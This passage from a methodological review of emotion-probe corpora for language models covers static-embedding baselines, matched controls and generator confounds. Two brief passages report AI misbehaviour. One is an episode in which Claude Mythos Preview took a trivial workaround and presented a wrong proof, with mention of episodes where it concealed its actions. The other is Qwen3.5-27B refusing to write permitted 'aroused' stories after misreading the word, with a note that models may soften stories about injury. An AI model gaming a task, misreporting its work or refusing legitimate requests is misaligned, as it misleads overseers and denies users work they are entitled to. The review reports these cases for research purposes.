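The core set has 192 vignettes, four for each combination of eight emotions and six kinds of situation, such as financial betrayal or medical failure. Each of these vignettes has a matched neutral version. Another 48 vignettes are less intense, and 48 more texts vividly describe things with no human stakes, such as a lathe machining brass. If a probe responds to these descriptions as much as to the emotional vignettes, it is probably detecting rich description rather than emotion.

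In one "rage" vignette, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4% and the brother co-signed the account. The vignettes are 82 and 81 words long and share the papers, the phone and the family, but they differ in style. The rage version uses three clipped sentences to describe the father picking up the phone, putting it down and picking it up again, where the neutral version has one long sentence. If the emotional vignettes are generally choppier, a probe could separate the versions by rhythm.

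Keeman banned the emotion words, their close synonyms, and phrases such as "lost his temper". He checked the vignettes against a list of emotion words, rewrote the ones that failed, and then tested the result with three automatic tools:

- A sentiment scorer, which adds up how pleasant the words are, found a difference between the emotional and neutral versions. But it rated amazement as negative and rage as slightly positive, so the tone of the words doesn't give away the emotion.
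- A lexicon that assigns words to emotions matched 6.0% of the words in the emotional versions and 7.1% in the neutral ones.
- A neural classifier trained on GoEmotions gave the emotional versions a 44% probability of being emotional, against 24% for the neutral ones. It named the right emotion for only 5.2% of the vignettes, compared with 82.5% for a set of texts that contain emotion words.

Keeman takes the last result as evidence that the vignettes convey emotion through the situation rather than the vocabulary. It could also mean that some vignettes don't clearly convey one emotion. A father robbed by his brother might feel grief or disgust as much as rage. The classifier's results are weak evidence on this point, since it has seven categories for eight emotions and scored below the 14.3% expected from guessing. Settling the question would require ratings from independent readers, and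 Keeman reports none.

His earlier study with 96 of these vignettes is somewhat reassuring. In six small Llama and Gemma models, trained probes classified the eight emotions almost as well without emotion words as with them, losing 1% to 7%. The probes also separated emotional from neutral versions perfectly, even in early layers. Perfect scores can't show differences between models, and the early-layer success could come from individual words like "withdrawal" and "died". The static-embedding baselines in the next section can test for this.

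The set is a good test of whether vectors built on stories depend on emotion words, but a weaker test of whether they depend on format, because the vignettes are themselves short stories. Most of the eight emotions have a close match among Anthropic's 171 words, such as "terrified" for terror, though admiration has none. Keeman also warns that dehumanizing language in the loathing vignettes may reveal the emotion, and that the admiration and amazement vignettes may differ from their controls in how interesting they are.

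### Designing a new set of scenarios

Six scenarios for each of twelve concepts would give 72 in total. At a success rate of 75%, the 95% interval would extend about ten percentage points either side, whereas with only twelve scenarios it would run from 43% to 95%. The situations should come from outside the construction topics, and each scenario should avoid the forbidden words for all the concepts, so that a scenario about a loving user, for example, doesn't describe the user as "grateful".

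Each scenario should have a matched control as its partner. For pain, a user might report resting a hand on a stove burner that they switched off two minutes ago, or two days ago. Pairs also solve the problem of offsets. If s′ is the partner of s, the difference between their scores is

x(s) · w(c) − x(s′) · w(c) = [x(s) − x(s′)] · w(c)

and the offset b · w(c) drops out exactly. A simple score is the share of pairs in which the intended probe is higher on the version with the concept, for which chance is 50%. To check that the response is specific, researchers can rank all the probes by the same difference. A general detector of bad news would raise "sad", "angry" and "afraid" together.

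Several people who don't know the intended labels should read each scenario and choose from the full list of concepts. They should answer separately what the writer feels and what a considerate reply would convey, since these can differ, as when someone cheerfully describes taking an overdose. Designers can then drop scenarios on which readers disagree, or publish the distribution of answers and accept "scared" where readers chose it as often as "afraid".

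Scenarios for base models need a format that doesn't depend on assistant training. A plain transcript with the labels "Human" and "Assistant" works, and Sofroniew and colleagues measured a base version of Claude at the colon after "Assistant". The section on running one corpus through several models covers the chat formats of particular models. Every scenario should also end with the same sentence, so that they don't differ in whether they end with a question mark or a period. The eight prompts that Sofroniew and colleagues wrote to separate the user's emotion from the assistant's all end with "What do you think?"

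Researchers should measure at both the end of the user's message and the colon, and compare each measurement with the matching human labels. Before running any model, they should write down the layer, the set of competing probes, the normalization, the baseline prompts and what counts as a success. They should also publish the activations so that others can apply a different rule later. Hollowell released his for all 46 layers, so anyone can rescore his twelve scenarios without running Gemma again.

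## Testing whether word choice alone explains the result

Stories about grief may mention similar things, such as a funeral, a photograph or an untouched plate, even if they never use the word "grief" or a synonym. A vector built from these stories might therefore track words that tend to accompany grief rather than the emotion itself. Testing on held-out topics doesn't rule this out, because characters can weep and stare at photographs in a story on any topic.

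In the October 2026 version of *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz tested this explanation by repeating several published analyses with static word embeddings in place of a language model's activations. A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, computed in advance from the words it tends to appear near, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". He represented each text by the average of its words' vectors, which means "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same vector. If this average can reproduce a result, the result is not evidence that a language model's layers contribute anything.

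### Emotion directions without a language model

Anthropic's stories are unpublished, so Barenholtz used 709 stories on 12 emotions that another model had written from Anthropic's prompt. He set aside a quarter of the topics, the same ones for every emotion, which left 188 stories for testing. He then built two directions for each emotion:

- The story direction comes from the stories by the usual procedure, including the neutral cleanup.
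- The word direction uses no stories. It is the static vector for the emotion's name minus the average vector for the other eleven names, with the same cleanup.

Barenholtz's main measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen story for the emotion scores higher than a randomly chosen story for another emotion. Suppose two angry stories score 5 and 2, and three stories for other emotions score 4, 1 and 0. The angry story scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. He also assigned each story to the emotion whose direction scored it highest, after standardizing the scores so that no direction had a built-in advantage.

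| Static embedding | AUC, story direction | AUC, word direction | Right emotion of 12, story direction | Right emotion of 12, word direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 0.75 | 42% | 28% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 0.78 | 48% | 33% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.80 | 51% | 31% |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8% | 8% |

Banning the emotion's name evidently still leaves many words that indicate it. One of Anthropic's sample stories for "desperate" is about a man who has lost his job, whose wife has left him, and who faces arrest. The story doesn't use the word "desperate" but contains many words that often occur near that word.

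The word directions come from single words, yet they achieve much of the story directions' improvement over guessing. They reach 75% to 80% of that improvement in AUC, but only 54% to 62% in picking the right emotion.

Barenholtz also tested human writing, using the Reddit comments in GoEmotions. Static embeddings reached an average AUC of 0.79 to 0.82 across 27 emotions. When he removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym, about a quarter of them, the AUC fell by only about 0.01. So even a thorough check for forbidden words can't rule out that word choice alone explains the result.

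He didn't run a language model on the emotion stories, so his results don't show how much better one would do. In *Reading Between The Lines*, the correct emotion ranked 3.9 on average among 23, ahead of about 87% of the others. That looks no better than the static embeddings, but the stories, emotions and scoring all differ. A baseline on the same stories would have shown how much Llama's layers contributed.

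### Pain sentences

For pain, Barenholtz could use the original sentences and compare his results with those for the 25 language models that Tagliabue and colleagues tested.

| Method | AUC, free wording | AUC, templated wording | Pain against intense positive experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting keywords and similar surface features | 0.73 | 0.67 | – |
| Averaged static embeddings | 0.85–0.88 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.66–0.71 |
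| 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 | 0.85–0.94 | Separated in every model |

The top row comes from an independent review, which concluded that words alone don't explain the separation. But static embeddings close about half the gap between surface features and language models. With a common neutral baseline, the cosine between pain and fear is also about the same in static embeddings (0.54 to 0.61) as in the language models (0.58 on average). The control sentences about painless injuries also score well below the pain sentences.

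The language models' clearest advantage is in telling pain from intense positive experiences, which averaged word vectors do poorly. The language models' pain vectors overlap more with sadness (a cosine of 0.38, compared with 0.10 to 0.19 for the static embeddings). The AUC advantage is somewhat inflated because each language model's figure comes from the best of many layers.

### Evidence that models go beyond word associations

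A higher score could still come from a better version of the same word associations. Barenholtz illustrates this with place names. Static embeddings explain 50% to 59% of the variation in the places' coordinates, and Llama-2-7B explains 88%. But most of Llama's advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Within countries, its predicted latitudes correlate with the true ones at only 0.35, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. A model with richer word associations would also be good at sorting by country, since places in one country share a language and institutions. For emotions, telling fear from joy is like sorting places by country, while telling "nervous" from "afraid" is more like locating a town within its country.

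Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, claims to have falsified the idea that models merely spot keywords. In that study, six models perfectly separated 96 emotional vignettes from neutral versions, and probes told the eight emotions apart with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99. But the baseline only matches texts against lists of emotion words and of pleasant and unpleasant words. The GoEmotions result shows that averaged word vectors do well even without emotion words.

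Keeman's matched controls make the test harder, but the two versions still differ in vocabulary. In Keeman's larger set of vignettes, the emotional versions had nearly three times as much negative wording, as measured by a sentiment scorer. Running static embeddings on the 192 matched pairs would show how well word choice alone distinguishes the two versions.

Barenholtz's baseline does not cover intervention experiments, which test whether a model uses a direction, not what the direction represents. Khan and colleagues removed the space spanned by their eight emotion vectors while two Qwen2.5 models judged whether tweets were positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they removed random directions and changed the activations by a similar amount. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, neither significant after correction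 for multiple tests. A direction that tracks funeral vocabulary could also help a model judge whether a text is positive, so a drop in accuracy does not show what the vectors represent. The steering results for emotion and pain vectors have the same limitation.

The number templates are better evidence against a purely word-based account, because Claude's "terrified" probe responds even when only the Tylenol dose changes.

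### The baseline inside Gemma

Hollowell measured what the layers add within a single model, Gemma 2 27B. Before the first layer, the model represents each token only by a static embedding from a lookup table. He took these embeddings for all the tokens in his stories and neutral dialogues, then built the vectors with the same procedure he had used at layer 31.

| Correlation with human ratings | Token embeddings | Layer 31 |
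|---|---|---|
| Valence, with neutral cleanup | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Valence, without cleanup | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Arousal, with neutral cleanup | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Arousal, without cleanup | 0.28 | 0.62 |

Much of the overall arrangement is already present in the token embeddings, before any layer runs. "Afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.96 in the embeddings and 0.99 at layer 31. The similarity tables for the embeddings and layer 31 have an RSA score of 0.88.

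If two models' tables each have a correlation of 0.88 with the same word-based table, and the models have nothing else in common, RSA between the models will still give a correlation of about 0.77 (0.88 × 0.88). Jeong found correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between models from five families. Jeong used different passages and models, so 0.77 isn't the right baseline for those results, but shared vocabulary could account for much of the agreement.

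A partial correlation removes the shared part. Write r for the correlation between two models' tables, and b₁ and b₂ for each table's correlation with the word-based one:

partial r = (r − b₁b₂) / √[(1 − b₁²)(1 − b₂²)]

If b₁ and b₂ are both 0.88, the partial correlation is 0.65 when r is 0.92 and about zero when r is 0.77.

### Why arousal is more informative and less stable

With the cleanup, the layers add 0.49 to the arousal correlation and 0.24 to the valence correlation. Without it, they add 0.34 for arousal and 0.30 for valence, so most of the contrast between arousal and valence depends on the cleanup. Hollowell's conclusion that the network has to build its own representation of arousal is therefore probably too strong.

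The low starting value also refers only to the second principal component, and arousal may lie elsewhere. In layers 0 to 26, arousal aligned better with the first or third component than with the second. Hollowell and Barenholtz both cite earlier researchers who recovered human emotion ratings from static word embeddings, though arousal wasn't among the leading components. The layers may therefore make arousal more prominent without creating it.

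Arousal is still the better measure for comparing models. The valence correlation is fairly high in the token embeddings and hardly varied across Hollowell's six Gemma 2 models, while the arousal correlation started much lower and varied far more. So when models are given the same stories, a difference in arousal is more likely to come from what their layers do.

The drawback is that arousal's correlation with any one component depends on the word list, as an earlier section showed, and on the layer. With a fixed sign convention, its correlation with the second component in Gemma was 0.47 at layer 17, −0.41 at layer 26 and 0.67 at layer 31. A weighted combination of the second and third components was steadier, with correlations of 0.71 at layer 26 and 0.75 at layer 31. Researchers can compare models on that combination, using the same word list and all layers. They should fit the baseline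 the same way, because a combination fitted to the ratings always correlates with them at least as strongly as either component alone.

### Situations that go with emotions

A vector could capture much more than word associations and still not represent an emotion. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that emotion vectors may track situations that people tend to describe in emotional language. Characters in stories about desperation usually have few options left, so the "desperate" vector might represent having few options.

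Peiris ran no new experiments and draws mainly on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model was trying to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during the attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial workaround. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented a proof that was wrong. Peiris takes this as a sign that the vectors track whether the model has a way forward. But a person who mistakenly believed in the proof would feel satisfied too, so the episode fits both explanations. Peiris proposes a sharper test, which is to run the emotion probes on episodes in which the model concealed what it was doing. Anthropic reported only other measurements for those episodes.

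A static baseline can't detect this problem, because a model may understand a situation without representing the emotion. The grid helps only partly, because given the topic "a tenant receives an eviction notice", the generator can still give the calm tenant savings and the desperate one none. Designers can write such facts into the topic, so that neither tenant has savings, both have two weeks to leave, and only their reactions differ.

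### Reporting the gain over the baseline

Barenholtz proposes that researchers report every decoding result alongside the result from static embeddings on the same items. The builders of a shared corpus can calculate this baseline once for each version. The calculation takes little compute and needs no access to a language model, and Barenholtz has released a script that runs it on any labeled set of texts. The builders should name the embedding file and publish the AUC for each concept on the held-out topics, for both the story direction and the word direction.

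Builders shouldn't try to get this score down to 0.5, because a story about grief with no grief-related vocabulary would be hard to write and probably hard to recognize. But if the score rose from 0.85 to 0.92 between versions, the new stories would probably be relying more on stock vocabulary. The baseline can also help explain differences between corpora. If static embeddings recover arousal better from Gemma's stories than from Apertus's, as the two models do, at least part of the difference is in the words.

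Each model's result can then include its gain over the baseline. Subtracting the same static score from every model shows how much each one adds, but leaves the differences between them unchanged. Using each model's own token embeddings as its baseline can change the ranking. Suppose the valence correlations are 0.72 for model A and 0.78 for model B, and their token embeddings score 0.48 and 0.60. Model B has the higher correlation, but model A's layers add more (0.24 against 0.18). Researchers should publish the original scores too, since a model isn't worse for starting with informative embeddings.

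AUC gains near the top of the scale look small, but going from 0.88 to 0.98 cuts the share of pairs in the wrong order from 12% to 2%. The gain is also worth reporting separately for emotions in different families and emotions in the same family, because richer word associations would mostly help with the first.

### Items with the same words and different meanings

Averaged word vectors can't distinguish texts that contain the same words in a different order. "I touched the pan before it cooled, not after" and "I touched the pan after it cooled, not before" have the same average, but only the first implies a burn. If a pain probe scores the first higher, the difference must come from how the model combines the words. As with the implicit scenarios, both texts should end with the same sentence.

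Sets of four sentences do the same for concepts that are hard to reverse by reordering. In this invented example, "tumor" contributes −3 to a happiness score, "pension" 1, "grown" 1 and "shrunk" −1.

| Subject | "has grown" | "has shrunk" |
|---|---|---|
| "Her tumor" | −2 (bad news) | −4 (good news) |
| "Her pension" | 2 (good news) | 0 (bad news) |

The two good-news sentences average −1, and so do the two bad-news ones. The two averages would be equal with any fixed word vectors, because the pairs contain exactly the same words. A language model's "happy" probe should score the good-news pair higher.

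A model could still pass by word association if it has learned that "tumor" and "shrunk" tend to occur together in relieved sentences. Using less familiar word combinations makes this less likely. Small models may also fail because they misread the sentence. Researchers can check for this by asking the model whether the sentence is good news, then report the probe's results separately for the items the model answers correctly.

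## Errors that language models introduce when they write the corpus

A language model that writes the stories will break some of the design's rules on topics, length and forbidden words. How much a fault matters depends largely on how evenly it is spread across concepts, because it affects a concept's vector only to the extent that its share of that concept's stories differs from the average. Even a rare fault can spoil a vector if most of the cases occur in one concept's stories, so builders should count errors separately for each concept.

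### Naming the concept

Small generators often name the emotion when the prompt forbids it. The 709 stories in Barenholtz's static-embedding test came from a corpus by Foluso Ogunlana, who used Anthropic's prompt to have Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write one story for each combination of 12 emotions and 100 topics. According to *World Properties without World Models*, Ogunlana discarded 493 of 1,300 generated texts, almost all for naming an emotion, and kept the 709 stories and 98 neutral dialogues. One story per combination would make 1,200, so about 41% of the stories were discarded.

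Discarding a failed story left its cell in the grid empty, because each cell had only one story. Between 41 and 91 stories remained for each emotion.

The gaps are probably not random, because a generator is likely to name an emotion more often on some topics than on others. Random gaps would do little harm. Between an emotion with 41 topics and one with 91, they would add random variation of about 0.12 times the typical effect of a single topic, compared with 0.45 for the nine-story design discussed earlier.

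Suppose 30 of the 100 topics involve a loss, and the generator uses the emotion's name in 80% of the "sad" stories on those topics and in 40% of the rest. Filtering out the stories that name the emotion leaves 48 "sad" stories, of which 6, or 12.5%, involve a loss. If the filter removes 10% of the "calm" stories on every kind of topic, the share of "calm" stories that involve a loss stays at 30%. The "sad" vector minus the "calm" vector then includes a loss direction with weight −0.175, so the filter has made "sad" point slightly away from loss.

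Dropping the affected topics for every emotion works when only an occasional pairing is impossible, but it fails at this error rate. If each story has a 59% chance of passing, all 12 stories on a topic will pass only 0.2% of the time, so builders have to regenerate the failed cells instead. If every cell is equally difficult, the emotion that kept 41 stories would need 2.4 attempts per cell on average, and about 0.5% of its cells would still be empty after ten attempts.

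A stronger generator makes far fewer of these errors. apathyofthestars found the emotion's own word in 0.32% (about 650) of the 205,140 stories that Qwen3.5-27B wrote for *emo-qwen*. Some of the difference from Ogunlana's 41% may be due to different checks, since Ogunlana seems to have rejected stories that named any emotion.

A search for the label alone also misses synonyms. One *Gemotions* story for "irate" includes the phrase "the anger was a tangible presence" but never uses the word "irate", so it passes a filter on the exact label. The word "anger" affects more than its own token, because the model processes every later token with "anger" in its context.

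A broader search produces more false positives. The checker that apathyofthestars used doesn't distinguish the emotion "kind" from "a kind of bread", and it flagged 7.3% of the "reflective" stories, largely because they mention reflections in mirrors and windows. These stories don't break the ban, but if stories for other emotions mention mirrors less often, the "reflective" vector will partly represent mirrors.

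A person or another model therefore has to judge the ambiguous matches, and each story that fails needs a replacement from the same cell.

### Misread words and refusals

The 60 stories missing from *emo-qwen* are all for "aroused", which has 1,140 stories instead of 1,200. Qwen3.5-27B treated the word as sexual and refused to write about it on five topics, even after four rounds of regeneration, and apathyofthestars warns that the emotion's vector reflects being alert or stimulated.

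Generators may have used the word "aroused" in different senses. In *Gemotions*, whose stories come from Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the vector for "aroused" clusters with those for "alert" and "stimulated". In Hollowell's data, which use Claude's stories, the vector for "infatuated" has a cosine of 0.548 with "aroused" and no more than 0.28 with any other vector. This suggests that many of Claude's "aroused" stories are about attraction. The two studies also used different subject models, so the vectors alone can't show whether the generators used the word differently, but reading a few dozen stories from each corpus would.

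If the generators did take the word in different senses, a comparison of "aroused" across the two studies would compare two different concepts. Builders can prevent this by adding a short definition to the prompt, such as "alert and physically activated, without sexual meaning", and publishing it with the corpus. "Mad" and "hurt" need definitions for the same reason, especially "hurt" in a corpus that covers both emotion and pain, where it could mean either insulted or injured.

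Refusals are easy to find because they tend to use the same few phrases. If 60 refusals stayed among a concept's 1,200 stories, the style of a refusal would have a weight of about 0.05 in that concept's vector. It is harder to notice when a model writes the story but makes it milder. This could be a serious problem for pain, since developers train many models to be careful with injury, abuse and self-harm. If readers rated each story's intensity as well as its concept, the ratings would show whether the stories for "physical pain" are milder than those for "fear".

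### Weak and stereotyped portrayals

Some stories follow every rule but don't convey the intended emotion. In a *Gemotions* story for "upset", a tired teacher receives a box of handmade journals from a former student who hated writing, and something like warmth spreads through her. In another story, for "irate", a woman recognizes an online friend across a library. A shiver runs down her spine and the blood drains from her face, which sounds more like fear than anger.

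apathyofthestars estimates that 5% to 10% of the *emo-qwen* stories convey their emotion weakly. The problem is worst when the topic and the emotion clash, as with a joyful character who learns that a favorite author plagiarized.

If 10% of the "joyful" stories were emotionally flat and the rest were unaffected, the "joyful" vector would keep its direction and lose a tenth of its length. But a story that fails to convey its assigned emotion often conveys the one its topic suggests. If the "joyful" stories fail mostly on bad-news topics, they add disappointment to the vector. The grid doesn't cancel this, because "disappointed" stories on the same topics won't fail in the same way.

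Stories that portray an emotion strongly can be too typical. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that vectors from such stories "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion". Their prompt somewhat encourages this by listing physical sensations and body language among the permitted ways to convey the emotion, and the obvious way to comply is to describe clenched jaws and pounding hearts.

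Hollowell found a possible consequence when he ran Gemma's vectors over 47,274 ordinary documents. He took the 20 passages that scored highest for each of sixteen fear words, such as "frightened" and "unnerved". The resulting 320 entries included only 72 different passages, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20. In these extreme cases, he writes, the fear family "behaves as a single racing-heart detector". The stories may not be the cause, because people also mention racing hearts when they write about fear. But a corpus in which every frightened character has a racing heart can't produce vectors that distinguish "unnerved" from "terrified".

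A stereotype can also concern who feels the emotion. If most of a generator's angry characters are men and most of its anxious ones are women, the difference between the anger and anxiety vectors includes gender. If the prompt doesn't assign the characters' genders, counting pronouns for each concept is enough to detect this.

Builders can get less typical portrayals by varying the prompt in the same way for every concept. For a quarter of the topics, for example, they could request a character who hides the feeling from everyone else in the scene, and for another quarter, a story with no bodily sensations. Hollowell's coding scheme had a category for quiet but clear portrayals, which shows that a reader can recognize an emotion without the usual gestures.

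### Stories that resemble each other

Twelve stories about an angry neighbor's fence contain less information than twelve unrelated stories would. Write ρ for the average correlation between the activations of two stories in the same cell, after removing what the concept and the topic each contribute overall. The number of independent stories that would average out random differences equally well is

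effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

| Correlation ρ | Value of 2 stories | Value of 12 stories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If stories in the same cell have a correlation ρ of 0.5, ten extra stories per cell add about as much information as half an independent story. The effective number of stories per cell can't exceed 1/ρ, however many the generator writes.

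To prevent this, the prompt includes an instruction to write diverse stories that don't repeat "the same turns of phrase". The generator can follow that instruction only within one batch, because it normally has no access to the stories it wrote for other cells. The same name or gesture can recur in thousands of batches. For example, two of the *Gemotions* stories for "irate" are about a woman called Emily, although one concerns her old schoolwork and the other a meeting in a library.

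If the name Emily appears as often in the calm stories as in the irate ones, the repetition is only wasteful. A plot or gesture that recurs across every topic for just one concept is more serious, because it keeps its full weight in that concept's vector. The torn paper in Anthropic's "angry" stories may be an example.

Human writers can also repeat themselves. *Amygdala Training Stories* was written by hand to avoid synthetic text, but according to the project's change log, both stories for "terrified" were about waiting for bad news. A vector built from them might represent waiting as much as terror. The developer added a third story, about a threat inside the house.

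Exact duplicates are the easiest kind of repetition to find. Van der Ben and colleagues had to remove duplicates from the stories by Apertus to get nine for each emotion. With so few stories, one that appeared twice would make up 22% of an emotion's material. A story that appeared under two emotions would also make their vectors more alike. apathyofthestars found no duplicates of either kind in *emo-qwen*, but this is weak evidence of variety, because two stories can have the same plot without sharing a sentence.

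Two better checks are listing the most common names and four-word phrases for each concept and estimating ρ from the activations of a pilot corpus. A pilot with four stories in each of a few hundred cells should show whether more stories per cell are worth generating. Builders can also assign a different name, place and opening event to each story within a cell, using the same assignments for every concept.

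### Length, style and leftover formatting

The Apertus stories are about 50% longer than the Gemma stories, though both models had the same prompt, which didn't specify a length.

Uneven lengths are especially harmful if a study pools all the tokens for a concept before averaging. Suppose an emotion has nine stories that average 215 words, the Apertus average, and one of them has 665 words, the length of the longest story in that corpus. That story gets 34% of the weight, in proportion to its share of the words. Averaging each story first, as in the formula for a(s), reduces its weight to 11%. Skipping the opening still affects stories unevenly, because about 37 words is 57% of a 65-word story and only 6% of a 665-word one.

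Builders can check length with a word count for each concept. Style is harder to check, because it includes sentence length, punctuation and the amount of dialogue. Builders can train a simple classifier to predict the concept from those features alone and score it on held-out topics. With twelve concepts, random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. A classifier that does much better has found differences that the vectors will contain too.

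Some of these differences are part of the concept, since angry people tend to speak in short sentences. Giving every story the same rhythm would make the writing stranger without making the vectors more accurate. It is probably enough to keep the length constant, balance the narration, and report how well style alone predicts the concept.

Formatting errors can arise when a program splits the generator's reply into stories. The prompt asks for a numbered label before each story, and the program cuts the reply at those labels. If the generator changes the format or adds a closing remark, some of that text can end up in a story. Hollowell removed such text from 0.09% of his stories, or about 185. Spread evenly, these errors would affect about one story per emotion, which is harmless, but if all 185 were in a single emotion, they would affect 15% of its stories.

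The position of an error also matters because the average skips the first 49 tokens, so it leaves out a stray label at the start but includes a closing remark. Searching for brackets, headings and phrases such as "Here are" finds most cases. Generators can also return the wrong number of texts. For eight topics in *emo-qwen*, Qwen3.5-27B kept returning 11 neutral dialogues when asked for 12, so a program should count the texts in every cell before anyone extracts vectors.

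### A change of generator partway through

Generating a large corpus can take days or weeks, and the provider may update or withdraw the model in that time. If the builders work through the concepts in alphabetical order and the model changes halfway, the new model's style enters the later concepts' vectors with weight +0.5 and the earlier ones' with weight −0.5. Principal component analysis might then find a component that separates the earlier concepts from the later ones.

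Hollowell used one dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout, so the model didn't change partway through. If the model does change, it helps to have the generator write the stories for all the concepts on one topic before moving to the next. The old model then covers the same topics for every concept, as does the new one, and the difference between the models cancels. The builders should shuffle the topics first so that the new model doesn't write all the held-out ones.

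An open-weight generator can change too if an outside company runs it. Companies often quantize a model (store its parameters with fewer digits to save memory), which can alter the text it produces. apathyofthestars used a single provider for all the stories and saved the model name, temperature and request number with each one, but the provider didn't disclose the quantization. Builders who run the model on their own hardware can also keep the quantization constant.

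It also helps to generate spare stories, such as three per cell when the design needs two. If a reader later rejects a story, its replacement will then come from the same model, even if the provider has since retired that model.

### When one model family writes, reads and judges

In the *emo-qwen* project, Qwen3.5-27B both generates the texts and is the model studied, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 is in the Anthropic study. *Gemotions* is a partial case, because its generator and subject are different models from the same developer.

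If a model's concept vectors are computed from stories it wrote, they may capture its writing habits as well as the concept. A model's own writing showed no general advantage in the crossed comparison of Apertus and Gemma, so the effect may be small, but two models are not much evidence.

Using the same model family as writer and judge seems riskier. Zhang and Zhong (2025) warned of this "classifier circularity" in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*. For example, if a Qwen model checked the "aroused" stories, it would probably apply the same reading of the word that shaped them, and pass them all. The high pass rate would show only that the writer and judge interpret the word the same way.

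Jafari, Lefever and Hoste (2026) separate these questions in their framework for evaluating emotional text written by language models, and two of its ideas suit a corpus check. The framework measures the emotion that people perceive in the text separately from the model's own consistency. It also accounts for how similar two emotions are, so confusing "afraid" with "scared" is penalized less than confusing it with "happy".

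A judge model should come from a developer that supplied neither the generator nor any subject model, and it shouldn't see the intended label. Asking "Does this character feel irate?" invites agreement, so the builders should instead ask which emotion on the list fits best and compare the answer with the label. People should judge some of the same stories so that the builders can estimate how often the judge model passes stories that readers would reject.

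### Human-written and mixed corpora

Like GoEmotions, other collections of human writing don't fit the grid. For *CR4-NarrEmote*, Piper and Budac had 3,738 volunteers label the emotions in 43,000 passages of published fiction and nonfiction from twelve genres and 150 years. They collected more than 200,000 labels, almost five per passage, which is a far better check than any of the model-written corpora has had. But grief and joy will appear in different situations, periods and genres, and the passages can name the emotion directly. Some of the books are probably also in the training data of many subject models.

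Texts that people write to order can follow the grid, but their cost keeps the sets small. *A Keyword-Free Clinical Stimulus Battery for Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion*, which presents Keeman's *AIPsy-Affect*, describes this problem in an earlier set with four vignettes per cell. The tests could reliably detect only differences in cosine similarity of 0.009 or more, but the observed differences were 0.001 to 0.005. Because the smallest detectable difference usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference of 0.005 would have taken about three times as many vignettes, and a difference of 0.001 about 81 times as many.

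Combining human and model writing can produce a large corpus, but the share of model-written text may then differ between concepts. Zhang and Zhong collected about 400,000 utterances from Reddit and balanced them across seven emotions by classifying, rewriting and generating text. Balancing usually takes more generated text for rare emotions than for common ones. If a model wrote 80% of the fear texts and 20% of the joy texts, the difference between the fear and joy vectors would include the model's style with weight 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

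The same mixture is harmless if every concept has the same share of each source. With two stories per cell, one generator can write the first-person story and another the third-person story. The builders can swap these roles on half the topics, which gives every concept the same balance of generators and narrators. If they label every story with its generator, researchers can also split the corpus by generator and check whether a result holds in both halves.

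For most projects, the best use of a limited budget is probably to have two or more generators write the full grid and to pay people to write a smaller set on the held-out topics. If vectors built from the model-written stories work equally well on the human-written ones, the vectors can't depend mainly on the generators' habits.

### What checking 300 stories proves

Hollowell coded 300 stories by hand and found that two didn't clearly depict the intended emotion and none used the word for it. His sample, like Anthropic's, had ten stories for each of thirty emotions, which he chose at random.

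The highest error rate compatible with no cases in 300 is the p for which such a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.99%

For the two failures, the limit is the p at which two or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time. The last two columns use the stricter upper end of a two-sided 95% interval.

| Found in 300 stories | 95% upper limit | In 205,200 stories | Two-sided upper limit | In 205,200 stories |
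|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 unclear stories | 2.08% | 4,276 | 2.39% | 4,899 |
| 0 uses of the emotion's own word | 0.99% | 2,039 | 1.22% | 2,508 |

The check therefore rules out a leak rate like the 41% in Ogunlana's corpus, but not one like the 0.32% in *emo-qwen*. At 0.32%, a sample of 300 would contain no leaks 38% of the time.

These limits assume that each story fails independently, but a misread word such as "aroused" can spoil all of a concept's stories. The check included only 30 of the 171 emotions, so it would miss a single spoiled emotion 82% of the time. If 14 emotions were spoiled, it would still miss all of them 6% of the time. Those 14 emotions would account for 16,800 stories, about four times the limit of 4,276 in the table.

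The limits also assume that the coder notices every failure. If Hollowell noticed only half of the unclear stories, the upper limit would double to about 4.2%, or about 8,500 stories. apathyofthestars estimates that 5% to 10% of the stories in *emo-qwen* are weak, which would mean 15 to 30 in a sample of 300, far more than the two Hollowell found. Claude may write better stories than Qwen, but Hollowell and apathyofthestars may also have had different standards for what counts as weak.

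A second coder makes it possible to estimate how many failures both coders missed. Suppose one coder rejects 10 stories, the other rejects 8, and 6 are on both lists. The second coder found 6 of the first coder's 10, or 60%, so the 8 stories on the second list are probably about 60% of all the failures. That gives an estimated total of 13.3, and the coders found 12 between them, so they probably missed one or two. The number missed will be higher if some stories are hard for everyone to judge.

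Spreading the sample over all the concepts would improve the check with little extra reading. Two stories from each of the 171 emotions make 342, which is 42 more than Hollowell read. An emotion whose stories were all spoiled would then contribute two spoiled stories to the sample, and an emotion with half its stories spoiled would contribute at least one 75% of the time. When a coder rejects a story, someone can read ten more from the same concept to find out whether the fault is isolated.

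## Freezing, versioning and releasing the corpus

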